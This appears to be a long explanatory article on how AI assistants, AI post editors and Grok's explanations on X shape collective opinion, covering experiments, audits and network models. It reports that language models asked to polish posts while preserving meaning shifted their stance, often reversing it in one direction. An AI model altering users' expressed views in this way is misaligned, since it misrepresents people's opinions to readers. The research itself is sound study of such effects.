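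After the first three extra posts, both groups had gained similar amounts of confidence. In the first experiment, the group with new experts kept gaining confidence over the next six posts, while the group with one expert levelled off. The second experiment showed much the same pattern. Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data, favoured such a difference by about 7 to 1 in the first experiment and 38 to 1 in the second.

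So people eventually notice repetition, at least in these conditions. But the voter with four friends is still in the range where one repeated source worked about as well as several independent ones. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded people from the single-expert group if they later misidentified the experts they had seen. In daily life, the opinion of someone who fails to notice that her friends all used one assistant still counts towards the average.

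Other studies find that a minority of participants do most of the discounting. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, an experiment by Alister and others (2025) with similar posts found a small overall preference for independent experts, but only 23% of participants showed it consistently. That is not far from the 14% to 17% in Enke and Zimmermann's number task, although the figures measure different things.

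### When several AI advisers agree

Three chatbots running on the same language model are as close to a single source as four articles quoting one expert. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put 127 people from Britain and the United States into group chats with three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant discussed one factual statement and one question of values, such as a policy preference, over four rounds. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100.

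All three agents disagreed with some participants throughout. With others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. With a third group, only one agent disagreed at first, but a second began to disagree in the third round and the last in the fourth.

On factual statements, people who faced three opposing agents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. At different points in the chat, their opinions had moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than those of people who saw the agents switch one by one. People who faced a single dissenter changed their opinions least and most slowly. Midway through the chat, they were also 0.67 to 0.80 standard deviations less confident than people who faced unanimous opposition. By the end, they were 0.77 standard deviations less confident than people who had watched the agents switch.

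Lee and Lee suggest that a gradual shift can feel like accumulating evidence even if the information stays the same. A voter could get a similar impression when friends consult the assistant on different days and adopt its view one after another.

Opinions shifted less, and less consistently, on value questions. Participants' comments also show that when the agents' agreement sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly.

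The experiment does not separate the effect of the agents' agreement from the effect of their arguments, because three opposing agents can raise more objections than one. It also does not measure how much people discounted the shared source, which would require a comparison with agents that ran on different models.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied questions with known answers. Their 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, then made a final prediction. Each adviser was a simple decision rule that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote the accompanying explanation.

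In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five advisers gave no further gain. High agreement among the advisers led people to rely on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement left people confused. If advisers that are right 70% of the time erred independently, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The advisers in the study all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and a majority of five would have been right less than 84% of the time.

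Agreement in this experiment depended on how the rules judged each case, so unanimous cases may also have differed from the others in difficulty. This makes the finding about agreement less secure than the one about the number of advisers, which Tsuchiya and Baba set themselves. They also cite an earlier experiment on social issues, in which people treated AI as a tool and did not take agreement among agents as a sign of reliability. Together with Lee and Lee's results, this suggests that agreement among AI advisers persuades people more when the question seems to have a right answer.

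### An experiment with friends who asked the same assistant

In these experiments, no one heard from human contacts who had visibly consulted the same assistant. A direct test would need the following steps.

1. A group of people, the contacts, estimate something privately, such as next year's average rent in their city. They then ask an assistant and give a revised estimate.
2. The researchers vary the assistant's answer at random within a plausible range, so that some groups get a higher figure than others.
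3. A new participant gives her own estimate, reads the assistant's answer and four contacts' revised estimates, and then estimates again.
4. Some participants see no information about where the contacts' estimates came from. Others see a label that says each contact asked the same assistant. A third group sees the label and each contact's estimate before asking.

The researchers could then measure how much weight the participant gives to the assistant's answer and how much to what the contacts knew themselves. Including some questions about values would show whether the difference Lee and Lee found also applies to human contacts.

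Both weights need to be measured because the assistant's weight alone could hide a failure. In the earlier example with four contacts who each add some knowledge of their own, a voter who counts every report as independent gives the assistant half the weight, three times what it should get. A voter who reads the label and then ignores her contacts also gives it half, because she has only its answer and her own opinion to combine. The label would have made her less accurate without reducing the assistant's influence on her.

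### Would a label reduce double counting?

Telling people "your contact also asked this assistant" would probably help them discount the shared source a little. Participants in the illusion-of-consensus experiments had similar information, since every article named the expert, and most discounted the repetition weakly or not at all. Connor Desai and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found independent sources more persuasive than a repeated one only when the materials strongly emphasised their independence. In Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, Connor Desai explains that the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

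Enke and Zimmermann's results support the same conclusion. The changes that worked in their experiments drew participants' attention to the separate guesses behind the averages, so they could see what each guess added. The nearest equivalent for an assistant would be a label showing, for example, that a friend was at 40 before asking the assistant and at 60 afterwards. The voter would then know the friend's own opinion and how far the answer moved him, both of which she would have to guess if the label only named the assistant.

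Even the better label has limits. Enke and Zimmermann found that people neglected overlap more when they had more messages, and they warn that making people aware of overlap in one setting may not help them in another. A platform would also have to record what its users believed before they asked, which many users would not want to share. A friend who has never used the assistant would carry no label, even if a colleague who had used it changed the friend's mind.

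A label showing that four friends had all used one assistant might make some people trust it more. In Yousif and colleagues' fourth experiment, 16% of participants said that articles citing the same source would be more believable than articles citing different ones. A developer would therefore need to measure whether a label lowers the assistant's total influence, and could not assume that naive counting is the worst case.

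## AI-edited posts and Grok's explanations on X

A label could tell the voter that her friend had asked an assistant about rent caps, but labels are harder to apply when the friend writes his own post and has an AI tool polish it. If the tool's wording shifts the opinion in the post, he and the voter may both miss it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how language models shift opinions when they edit posts, and modelled how those shifts could affect a whole network. They also audited a feature on X, formerly Twitter, that explains posts to readers.

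### How models change the posts they edit

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. In one task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the other, they improved a real tweet. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. They submitted each text with three different requests, such as "Improve the following post", and collected five responses to each request.

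Five classifiers compared each text with typical human-written texts on both sides. The weighted average of their results was the text's opinion score, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, the classifiers put about 90% of the arguments and 87% of the tweets on the correct side. If a tweet scores 0.70 and its edited version scores 0.97, the edit has a bias of +0.27.

Gemma 3 12B, the model the paper examines most closely, shifted tweets by a statistically significant amount on all six topics in the tweet-editing task, towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, a summary of the research, reports that different models tended to push in similar directions, for gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

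Those results exclude posts whose stance was reversed by the edit, because few people would publish an edit that contradicts their view. Such reversals were common for some models and were mostly in one direction. The table gives the percentage of edited tweets on two topics whose stance was reversed.

| Model | Feminism: against to for | Feminism: for to against | Atheism: for to against | Atheism: against to for |
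|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8 | 0.4 | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 1.2 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59.4 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.7 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking ice and ended with a hashtag that called climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote it as a sincere warning and tagged it #ClimateAction.

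All nine models moved tweets towards feminism far more often than away from it. They agreed less about atheism, where GPT-5.6 Luna's few reversals mostly went the other way. Qwen3 8B was close to neutral on most topics when reversals were excluded. Still, the overall similarity suggests that using editors from several companies would not expose a population to independent biases. The earlier comparison of language models similarly found that different companies' products often make the same mistakes.

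A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how it will edit. Opinions and edits were moderately correlated across models and topics, but on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions yet tended to edit against it.

One weakness of the scores is that a clearer post can score as more extreme even if its opinion is the same. In one example, a Hillary Clinton supporter joked that her campaign should stop emailing him. Qwen3 32B's cheerful rewrite said much the same thing, but the score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Clearer wording alone should push supporters' and opponents' scores in opposite directions, though, so its effect should largely cancel out in the average. The classifiers might also mistake a polished, friendly tone for support, which is harder to rule out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that telling Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views moved the bias in the expected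 direction, which suggests that the scores reflect political content. They also recommend repeating the test with human participants.

### An extra neighbour with a fixed opinion

To work out what biased edits do to a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues start from the Friedkin–Johnsen rule and add one step. Before anyone sees person j's opinion x_j, the AI changes it to

y_j = m x_j + (1 − m) ν

Here ν is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7, a friend whose opinion is 0.40 publishes a post that reads as 0.43. Editing would not change a post at 0.7.

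Putting the edited opinions into the rule gives

x_i(k+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) m Σ_j W_ij x_j(k) + (1 − λ_i)(1 − m) ν

The last term is the same in every round and acts like an extra neighbour whom everybody listens to and whose opinion is always ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor". It also has the same form as the assistant's term in the earlier updating rule, with ν as the answer and a direct weight β_i of (1 − λ_i)(1 − m). This correspondence follows from the two formulas and is not in the paper. With λ_i = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the weight is 0.07, so the long-run result is the same as if everyone had consulted an assistant that always answers ν and given its answer 7% of the weight, even though nobody in this model has asked the AI a question.

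Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5. The editor with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7 raises the average opinion expressed in posts by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this increase the one-off bias. If everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.3, they give other people's posts a weight of 0.7, so average opinion rises by 0.014 in the first round. In the second round people write from their new opinions and the AI edits those posts too. The total rise reaches 0.023 after that round and eventually levels off at 0.038.

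The amplification factor is the long-run shift in average opinion divided by the one-off bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that it equals

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. It exceeds 1 whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which for m = 0.9 means an anchoring weight λ below about 0.47. The following figures apply the formula to an editor whose neutral point is 0.2 above average opinion.

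| Anchoring weight λ | Share kept, m | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.108 |

The last row has a small amplification factor but the largest shift, because an editor that rewrites heavily already has a large one-off bias. A developer could therefore reduce the factor by making its editor more intrusive, so limiting the factor alone is a poor approach.

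The proof assumes that the AI edits everyone's posts, that everyone has the same anchoring weight, and that W is doubly stochastic, meaning that its columns as well as its rows sum to 1. Everyone then receives the same total attention. The three-person network from earlier sections is not doubly stochastic, since person 2 receives 4/3 and the others 5/6 each. If everyone starts with the same opinion, the formula works for any W. It can fail when the people with the most listeners start with different opinions from the rest. That case needs the general influence formula derived in a later section.

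Avoiding the editor does not protect people, because the influence comes from reading posts. If 60% of people use the editor and everyone gives 60% of their attention to those users, a rough calculation, again not in the paper, shows the average rising by about 0.025 instead of 0.038. The rise is the same for people who never use the editor as for those who do.

### Simulating the effect on Twitter accounts

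Real networks are not doubly stochastic and real edits are not linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations. They used the follower connections among 81,306 Twitter accounts and estimated the AI's transformation from Gemma 3 12B's actual edits on each topic. They randomly chose some accounts to be AI users and assumed that Gemma edited everything those accounts posted. About half of the accounts (the share varied by run) began with opinions clustered around 0.75, and the rest around 0.25. They repeated each 100-round run 20 times.

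On abortion, 40% of accounts leaned in favour. Average opinion began on the "against" side and stayed there when nobody used the AI, but it became more favourable as the share of AI users grew. Across topics, larger editing biases were associated with larger shifts in average opinion. Average opinion in the Twitter network settled even though some individual opinions never did.

The largest amplification was 8.9, which means that average opinion shifted 8.9 times as far as the one-off bias. It occurred in the simulations on abortion with 60% of accounts using Gemma, where Tsirtsis and colleagues varied the average anchoring weight and the share of accounts that initially leaned in favour. The shift grew as anchoring weakened, and it was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

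The formula gives only a rough sense of how unusual those conditions are, because the simulation does not meet its assumptions. Under those assumptions, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require an anchoring weight of about 0.1 or less. A ratio can also be high because its denominator is small, so an amplification of 8.9 applied to a very slight bias may move opinion less than an amplification of 2 applied to a strong one.

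In another version of the simulation, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger. Average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias, even though fewer posts passed through the editor.

The network and the edits in these simulations came from real data, but people's responses to the edited posts were simulated. The initial opinions, the anchoring weights, and the rule that people average what they read were all assumptions. The simulations therefore show that a small editing bias could grow under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, but not how much it has grown on any platform.

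### The instruction behind Grok's bias

X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to give background on somebody else's post. X publishes the instructions it gives Grok for this task, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature outside the platform. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account, and had Grok 4.1 Fast explain each one five times. Every explanation contained three short claims, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

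When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its side and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues define support bias as the probability that a claim about a pro-life post is pro-life, minus the probability that a claim about a pro-choice post is pro-choice. They estimate it at 0.24, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones, a difference of 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08).

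The two sets of posts may have differed in ways that called for different explanations, so the gap alone does not prove that Grok was biased. To address this, the researchers ran a second test in which they kept the posts the same and removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. The third guideline asked for truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and told Grok to remain objective. Including it raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both biases.

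Gemma's edits had pushed abortion posts in the opposite direction, towards "in favour". The direction of an AI system's influence can therefore depend on a line of instructions as well as on the model. If X changed the guideline, an audit of the old version would no longer describe the feature, even if Grok stayed the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues also argue, in a legal analysis, that EU law may not adequately address such biases.

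The audit covered posts about ten years old on one subject, and it measured Grok's output but not its effect on readers. The mathematical model also fits explanations less well than edits, because it assumes that readers see only the transformed opinion. Someone who presses the button has usually seen the original post and can compare it with what Grok adds.

### Grok's answers in public

The button opens a private chat on the reader's screen. X users can also tag Grok in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the conversation. Indicator, a news outlet that covered early research on the bot, reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to it in its first six months on the platform.

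In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025. They also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the assistants' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants had not requested the fact-checks themselves, so this improvement is evidence that a public answer can influence onlookers. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. The party difference suggests that the direct weight β_i varies with politics once people know which assistant they are hearing from.

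Few people see most of Grok's public answers, however. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something. The median reply from Grok had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, so they concluded that the main reader is usually the person who asked. For the second half of 2025, *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that began those conversations had a median of 39,304.

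The median understates the total audience because a few replies reached far more people than the rest, raising the mean to 147 views. Mei and colleagues also report that Grok replied about 13,000 times an hour on average. Multiplying the two gives around 1.9 million views an hour, or more than 300 million a week, though this calculation is not theirs and one person can account for many views. Those views are spread over answers about very different posts, so they add up to influence in one direction only if the answers lean the same way, as the explanations of abortion posts did.

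View counts for a reply also leave out people who hear its content from somebody else. Mei and colleagues classified 18.9% of exchanges as attempts to get support for an argument. They also saw users quote Grok's earlier posts to back up a point without asking it again. Someone who reads such a quotation and later sees the original answer has read the same source twice.

In a dispute over a popular post, Grok often answers before human fact-checkers do. X's Community Notes lets volunteers write corrections, which appear under a post once enough raters with different views find them helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that users had asked Grok first in 85.7% of cases where a note eventually appeared. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and counted about thirty Grok answers for every questioned post that displayed a note.

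Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of posts to be true when it gave a clear verdict, so it does not simply confirm people's doubts. They also report later figures from Renault and colleagues' research, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the research, which used fewer posts, found a wider gap, with rates of 54.5% and 64.0% respectively.

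Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. An onlooker can see that an answer came from Grok but usually cannot tell what Grok relied on. If Grok drew on a news report that a friend has already shared, its answer will look like confirmation from a second source.

### How editing differs from answering

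Readers can see that a public answer comes from Grok, but an edited post appears under the writer's name. To discount the AI's contribution, a reader would need to know that the writer had used a tool and what the original draft said. If the voter reads posts from three friends who all use the same AI editor, she may treat their agreement as independent. Her correlation neglect would then come from missing information rather than poor reasoning, since nothing on her screen reveals the shared source.

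An answer first affects the person who asked for it, whereas an edited post first affects its readers. In the editing model, the tool changes what the writer appears to think, and readers respond to that. The writer's own opinion changes only later, after reading other people's posts, unless the model counts the attention writers pay to their own posts. Almost all of the influence reaches people through other users' posts, so limiting how far the tool changes its own user's mind would miss most of it. In practice, the tool may also influence the writer directly. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated language model affected users' views.

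Unlike a fixed answer, an edit also depends on what the writer already thinks, and posts far from the AI's neutral point change the most. So an editor can have no bias on average and still move people, like the assistant that always answered 50 in the divided town. Suppose the two halves of that town start at 0.2 and 0.8, and each half reads only its own members' posts. An editor with m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.5 raises the first group's posts by 0.03 and lowers the second group's by the same amount. The average one-off bias and the long-run shift in average opinion are both zero. But with an anchoring weight of 0.3, the first group ends up at 0.257 and the second at 0.743, so everyone has moved by almost 0.06.

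Developers can measure editing bias without recruiting anyone, by comparing each draft with its edited version. To measure how much an answer changes the opinion of the person who asked, they have to ask that person. A limit on edits is therefore easier to check than a limit on how much answers change opinions. It needs to apply separately to drafts on each side of an issue, because the editor in the example would have met a limit on the average alone.

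## An assistant that learns from the people it advises

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that their AI editor never changes, but developers retrain many assistants on text that people write, some of which repeats what an assistant told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop. Its assistant has no opinion of its own and answers with an average of what people believe, so it can influence them only by changing whose beliefs count for more.

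### The feedback loop

As in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, everyone starts with an independent, unbiased but imprecise estimate of the truth, and nobody learns anything from outside after that. People talk for one round while the assistant forms its first answer from their initial estimates. From then on, two rules apply:

a(k+1) = ρ a(k) + (1 − ρ) Σ_j α_j x_j(k)

x_i(k+1) = β_i a(k) + (1 − β_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(k)

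The training weight α_j is person j's share of the data the assistant learns from, and the shares sum to 1. A group may have a large share because it posts more or because the developer gave it one. At each refresh, the assistant keeps a fraction ρ of its old answer, so a lower ρ means faster updating. If the answer is 60 and the training average is 50, the next answer is 55 with ρ = 0.5 and 59 with ρ = 0.9. The second rule is the earlier one with the assistant's term but without anchoring.

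Under these rules everyone, including the assistant, ends with the same opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this consensus with the plain average of all the initial estimates, which is the best way to combine equally precise estimates. The distance between the two is the learning gap. The assistant improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

Their first theorem gives the consensus directly:

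consensus = (α + zW) x(0) / (1 + z1), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)W)⁻¹

Here α is a row of training weights, B is the diagonal matrix of direct weights β_i, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a column of ones. The inverse adds up chains of attention of every length, so z accounts for people who reach the assistant's training data only through others. The formula combines the assistant's first answer, αx(0), with what people believed after their first round of conversation, Wx(0). If everyone has the same direct weight β, the first answer's share of the consensus is β / (β + 1 − ρ).

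### A majority twice the size of the minority

Acemoglu and colleagues then split the population into two groups that talk mostly among themselves. Homophily, h, is the probability of a link between two members of the same group divided by the probability of a link across groups. The numerical examples below apply the paper's formulas to invented values and do not appear in the paper.

Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 3. A majority member gives her own group 2 × 3 = 6 times as much attention as she gives the minority, so the shares are 6/7 and 1/7. A minority member gives 2/5 of her attention to the majority and 3/5 to the minority. If all estimates count equally, the majority's weight in the consensus should be 0.667. Without an assistant it is 14/19, or 0.737, because majority members listen mostly to each other, while minority members also listen a good deal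 to the majority.

Now everyone gives the assistant a direct weight of 0.2, ρ is 0.5, and 80% of the training weight is on the majority. The formula gives z = (1.892, 0.608), which sums to 2.5. To find the majority's weight, set its initial opinion to 1 and the minority's to 0:

(0.8 + 1.892 × 6/7 + 0.608 × 2/5) / 3.5 = 0.761

The assistant has increased the majority's excess influence. Putting two thirds of the training weight on the majority, in proportion to its population, reduces its influence to 0.710 by the same calculation. That is still above its population share of 0.667, because people still talk to one another and the assistant keeps learning from the result. A training share of about 0.556 would bring the majority's influence down to 0.667.

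When everyone relies on the assistant equally, the consensus stays unchanged if the majority accounts for 73.7% of the training data, because the assistant then gives the majority the same weight it already has in the network. Training data can therefore slightly over-represent the majority, at 70% for example, and still reduce the majority's influence.

### When updating is too fast

The assistant's speed changes how much the training weights matter. The table keeps the direct weight at 0.2 and varies ρ.

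| ρ | First answer's share of the consensus | Majority's weight, 80% training share | Majority's weight, two-thirds training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.716 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.782 | 0.687 |

A slow assistant keeps repeating its first average while people move towards it. As ρ approaches 1, the consensus approaches that average, and the network no longer affects the outcome. Whether this helps or does harm depends on how good the training weights are.

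A developer who knew the network and everyone's reliance on the assistant could always find training weights that help. In the example with ρ = 0.5, learning improves if the majority's training share is between about 0.376 and 0.737, but this range changes with usage. If the share stays at two thirds while the minority gives the assistant a direct weight of 0.5 and the majority gives it only 0.02, the majority's weight rises to 0.740. This is slightly worse than with no assistant, because the minority now hears even more of the majority's opinion. If the two groups swap direct weights, the majority's weight falls to 0.680.

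The assistant's effect also depends on homophily. Suppose a developer tries to protect the minority by giving the majority a training share of only 0.4, with direct weights back at 0.2. If the groups mix freely, social learning without the assistant has no gap, and the assistant creates one of 0.076. At h = 3 the assistant reduces the gap from 0.070 to 0.061, and at h = 20 it increases it from 0.122 to 0.157. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when reliance is low enough and the majority's training share is below one half. If the majority's training share instead exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's, the assistant worsens learning at every level of homophily, and the gap grows as homophily rises. For a majority twice the minority's size, that threshold is 0.8.

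Their main theorem concerns a developer who knows neither the homophily nor the usage. It covers every homophily value from a lower limit above 2π to an upper limit above 20π, and every pair of direct weights between 0 and 1. A training share counts as robust if it improves learning in all of these cases. The theorem states that there is a threshold ρ*, between 0 and 1, such that:

- if ρ is below ρ*, the set of robust training shares has measure zero, so no range of shares works, however narrow;
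- if ρ is above ρ*, the set has positive measure.

A low ρ means fast updating, so an assistant below the threshold updates too fast. The proof also shows that ρ* is at least one half.

The threshold can be much higher than that. When the majority is twice the minority's size and homophily is anywhere from 5 to 41, the formulas in the proof give a ρ* of about 0.98. The assistant would have to keep about 98% of its old answer at every refresh for any training share to be safe. At ρ = 0.99, training shares from about 0.58 to 0.69 are safe.

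This strict requirement comes largely from the range of networks. At h = 41, people are 41 times as likely to have a link within their group as across groups. If the developer knew that h was exactly 3, shares between 0.571 and 0.637 would improve learning at ρ = 0.5, however much each group relied on the assistant, and a narrower range would do so at any speed. The theorem does not cover this case, since h = 3 is below 2π = 4, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that their limits on homophily are sufficient for the result, not necessary. Fast updating is dangerous mainly when the developer is very unsure how divided the population is, so measuring the network better could be an alternative to retraining more slowly.

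### Separate assistants for separate subjects

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global assistant with several local ones. Their model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. For example, the majority might know about housing and the minority about farming. Each local assistant covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it. Each group relies more on the assistant for its own topic than the other group does.

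Under these assumptions, local assistants improve learning on both topics compared with having no assistant, at any updating speed. Replacing them with a single global assistant makes learning worse on at least one topic. The table gives the informed group's weight in the consensus on each topic, which is ideally 1, for h = 3 and ρ = 0.5. The local assistants get a direct weight of 0.3 from the informed group and 0.1 from the other, and the global one gets 0.2 from everyone.

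| | Housing (majority informed) | Farming (minority informed) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Global, two-thirds training share | 0.710 | 0.290 |
| Local | 0.853 | 0.528 |

The proof uses the fact that a global assistant produces the same group weights on every topic, and those weights sum to 1. If the majority has a weight of 0.710 on housing, it also has 0.710 on farming, where it knows nothing. The two shortfalls from the ideal therefore always sum to 1. With local assistants they sum to less, 0.619 in this example, so the global assistant must do worse on at least one topic.

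"Global" here means that the assistant uses the same training weights for every topic. The local housing assistant follows the same equations as a global one that learns about housing only from the majority. A large assistant that gave more weight to informed people on each topic could match the local ones, so the theorem supports topic-specific training more than it supports small assistants. Someone still has to identify who is informed, which is much harder for a forecast about rent caps than for a report on this year's harvest.

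The model also gives uninformed people an initial opinion of zero, which counts against the truth like any other opinion. A person who says "I don't know" and waits to hear from others would do less damage. The assumption about who relies on which assistant also looks doubtful, because people may consult an assistant most on the subjects they know least about, but it hardly matters in this example. If the informed group gives its assistant 0.1 and the other group gives it 0.3, the informed groups' weights become 0.823 and 0.556, still well above the figures without an assistant.

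### What a limit on movement would miss

Suppose the majority starts at 40 on rent caps and the minority at 70. The plain average is 50. The town settles at 47.9 without an assistant and at 47.2 with the assistant that has an 80% majority training share. This 0.7-point difference would satisfy a guarantee that the assistant moves average opinion by no more than one point.

On another issue, the majority might start at 70 and the minority at 40. The assistant then moves the town's final opinion up by the same 0.7 points, from 62.1 to 62.8. On both issues, the minority's weight has fallen from 0.263 to 0.239, a loss of about 9% of its influence, but an auditor who averages the two shifts finds no bias because they cancel.

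A limit on movement towards the assistant's answer also fails because the answer itself moves. Once the town reaches consensus, the assistant agrees with everyone and no conversation changes anyone's mind. A test at that point would find no influence, even though the redistribution has already happened.

The alternative is to limit the change in each group's weight. In the two-group model, the shift on any issue equals the change in the majority's weight multiplied by the distance between the groups' initial averages. Here the shift is 0.0245 × 30 ≈ 0.7 points. A limit on the change in weight therefore covers every issue, provided attention and reliance are the same on all of them. Checking this limit requires estimating the weights people would have without the assistant, so the limit concerns the presence effect.

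Such a limit can conflict with a limit on errors. Suppose a fault raises one of the assistant's answers by one point, after which the normal rules resume. With equal direct weights, the consensus shifts permanently by β / (β + 1 − ρ) points, the same expression as the first answer's share. At β = 0.2, the shift is 0.29 points with ρ = 0.5 and 0.67 points with ρ = 0.9. Slower updating makes robust training weights easier to find, but it also increases the lasting effect of a single mistake. A developer who slowed retraining as a safeguard would need stricter checks on each answer.

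### How much depends on the assumptions

These results are mathematical. Acemoglu and colleagues released the March 2026 version as a working paper without peer review, and they suggest experiments on training weights as future work.

The learning gap may be very small under the model's assumptions. In a large population, individual errors cancel within each group, so both groups' averages are close to the truth and it hardly matters how the consensus weights them. With 200 people in the majority, 100 in the minority and individual errors of about 10 points, the group averages typically differ by 1.2 points. The assistant with the 80% training share would then leave the town about 0.12 points from the plain average, compared with 0.09 without the assistant. In a large city both figures would be negligible. The proofs obscure this because they set the groups' initial opinions to 1 and 0. Redistribution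 has serious consequences when groups differ systematically, for example because of their values or local knowledge. But if they differ because one group is mistaken, counting everyone equally is no longer the right benchmark.

People in the model also receive information only once. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent could investigate for itself, with a penalty and some risk of failure, or copy another agent or an AI without one. The AI matched the population's average behaviour. Agents that behaved appropriately were more likely to survive, and newcomers inherited survivors' ways of learning. In the long run, about 58% of agents behaved appropriately, the same share as when every agent had to investigate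 for itself. Copying spread until too few agents were investigating for copying to have an advantage. So an assistant that only reflects the population can attract many users without improving what they collectively know, even if its training weights are perfect.

Segregation can also be helpful when knowledge depends on what people do. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) studies people who learn from others' risky choices. It finds that homophily can help a group whose members see many such choices and hurt a group whose members rarely take the risk.

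*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a related model in which AI advice affects how much effort people put into learning. If effort falls easily and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually vanish. Better pooling of human-produced knowledge always helps in that model, so a well-designed aggregator looks more attractive there than it does here. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts and no overlapping generations, and argues that adding the missing agent would change its conclusions about stability.

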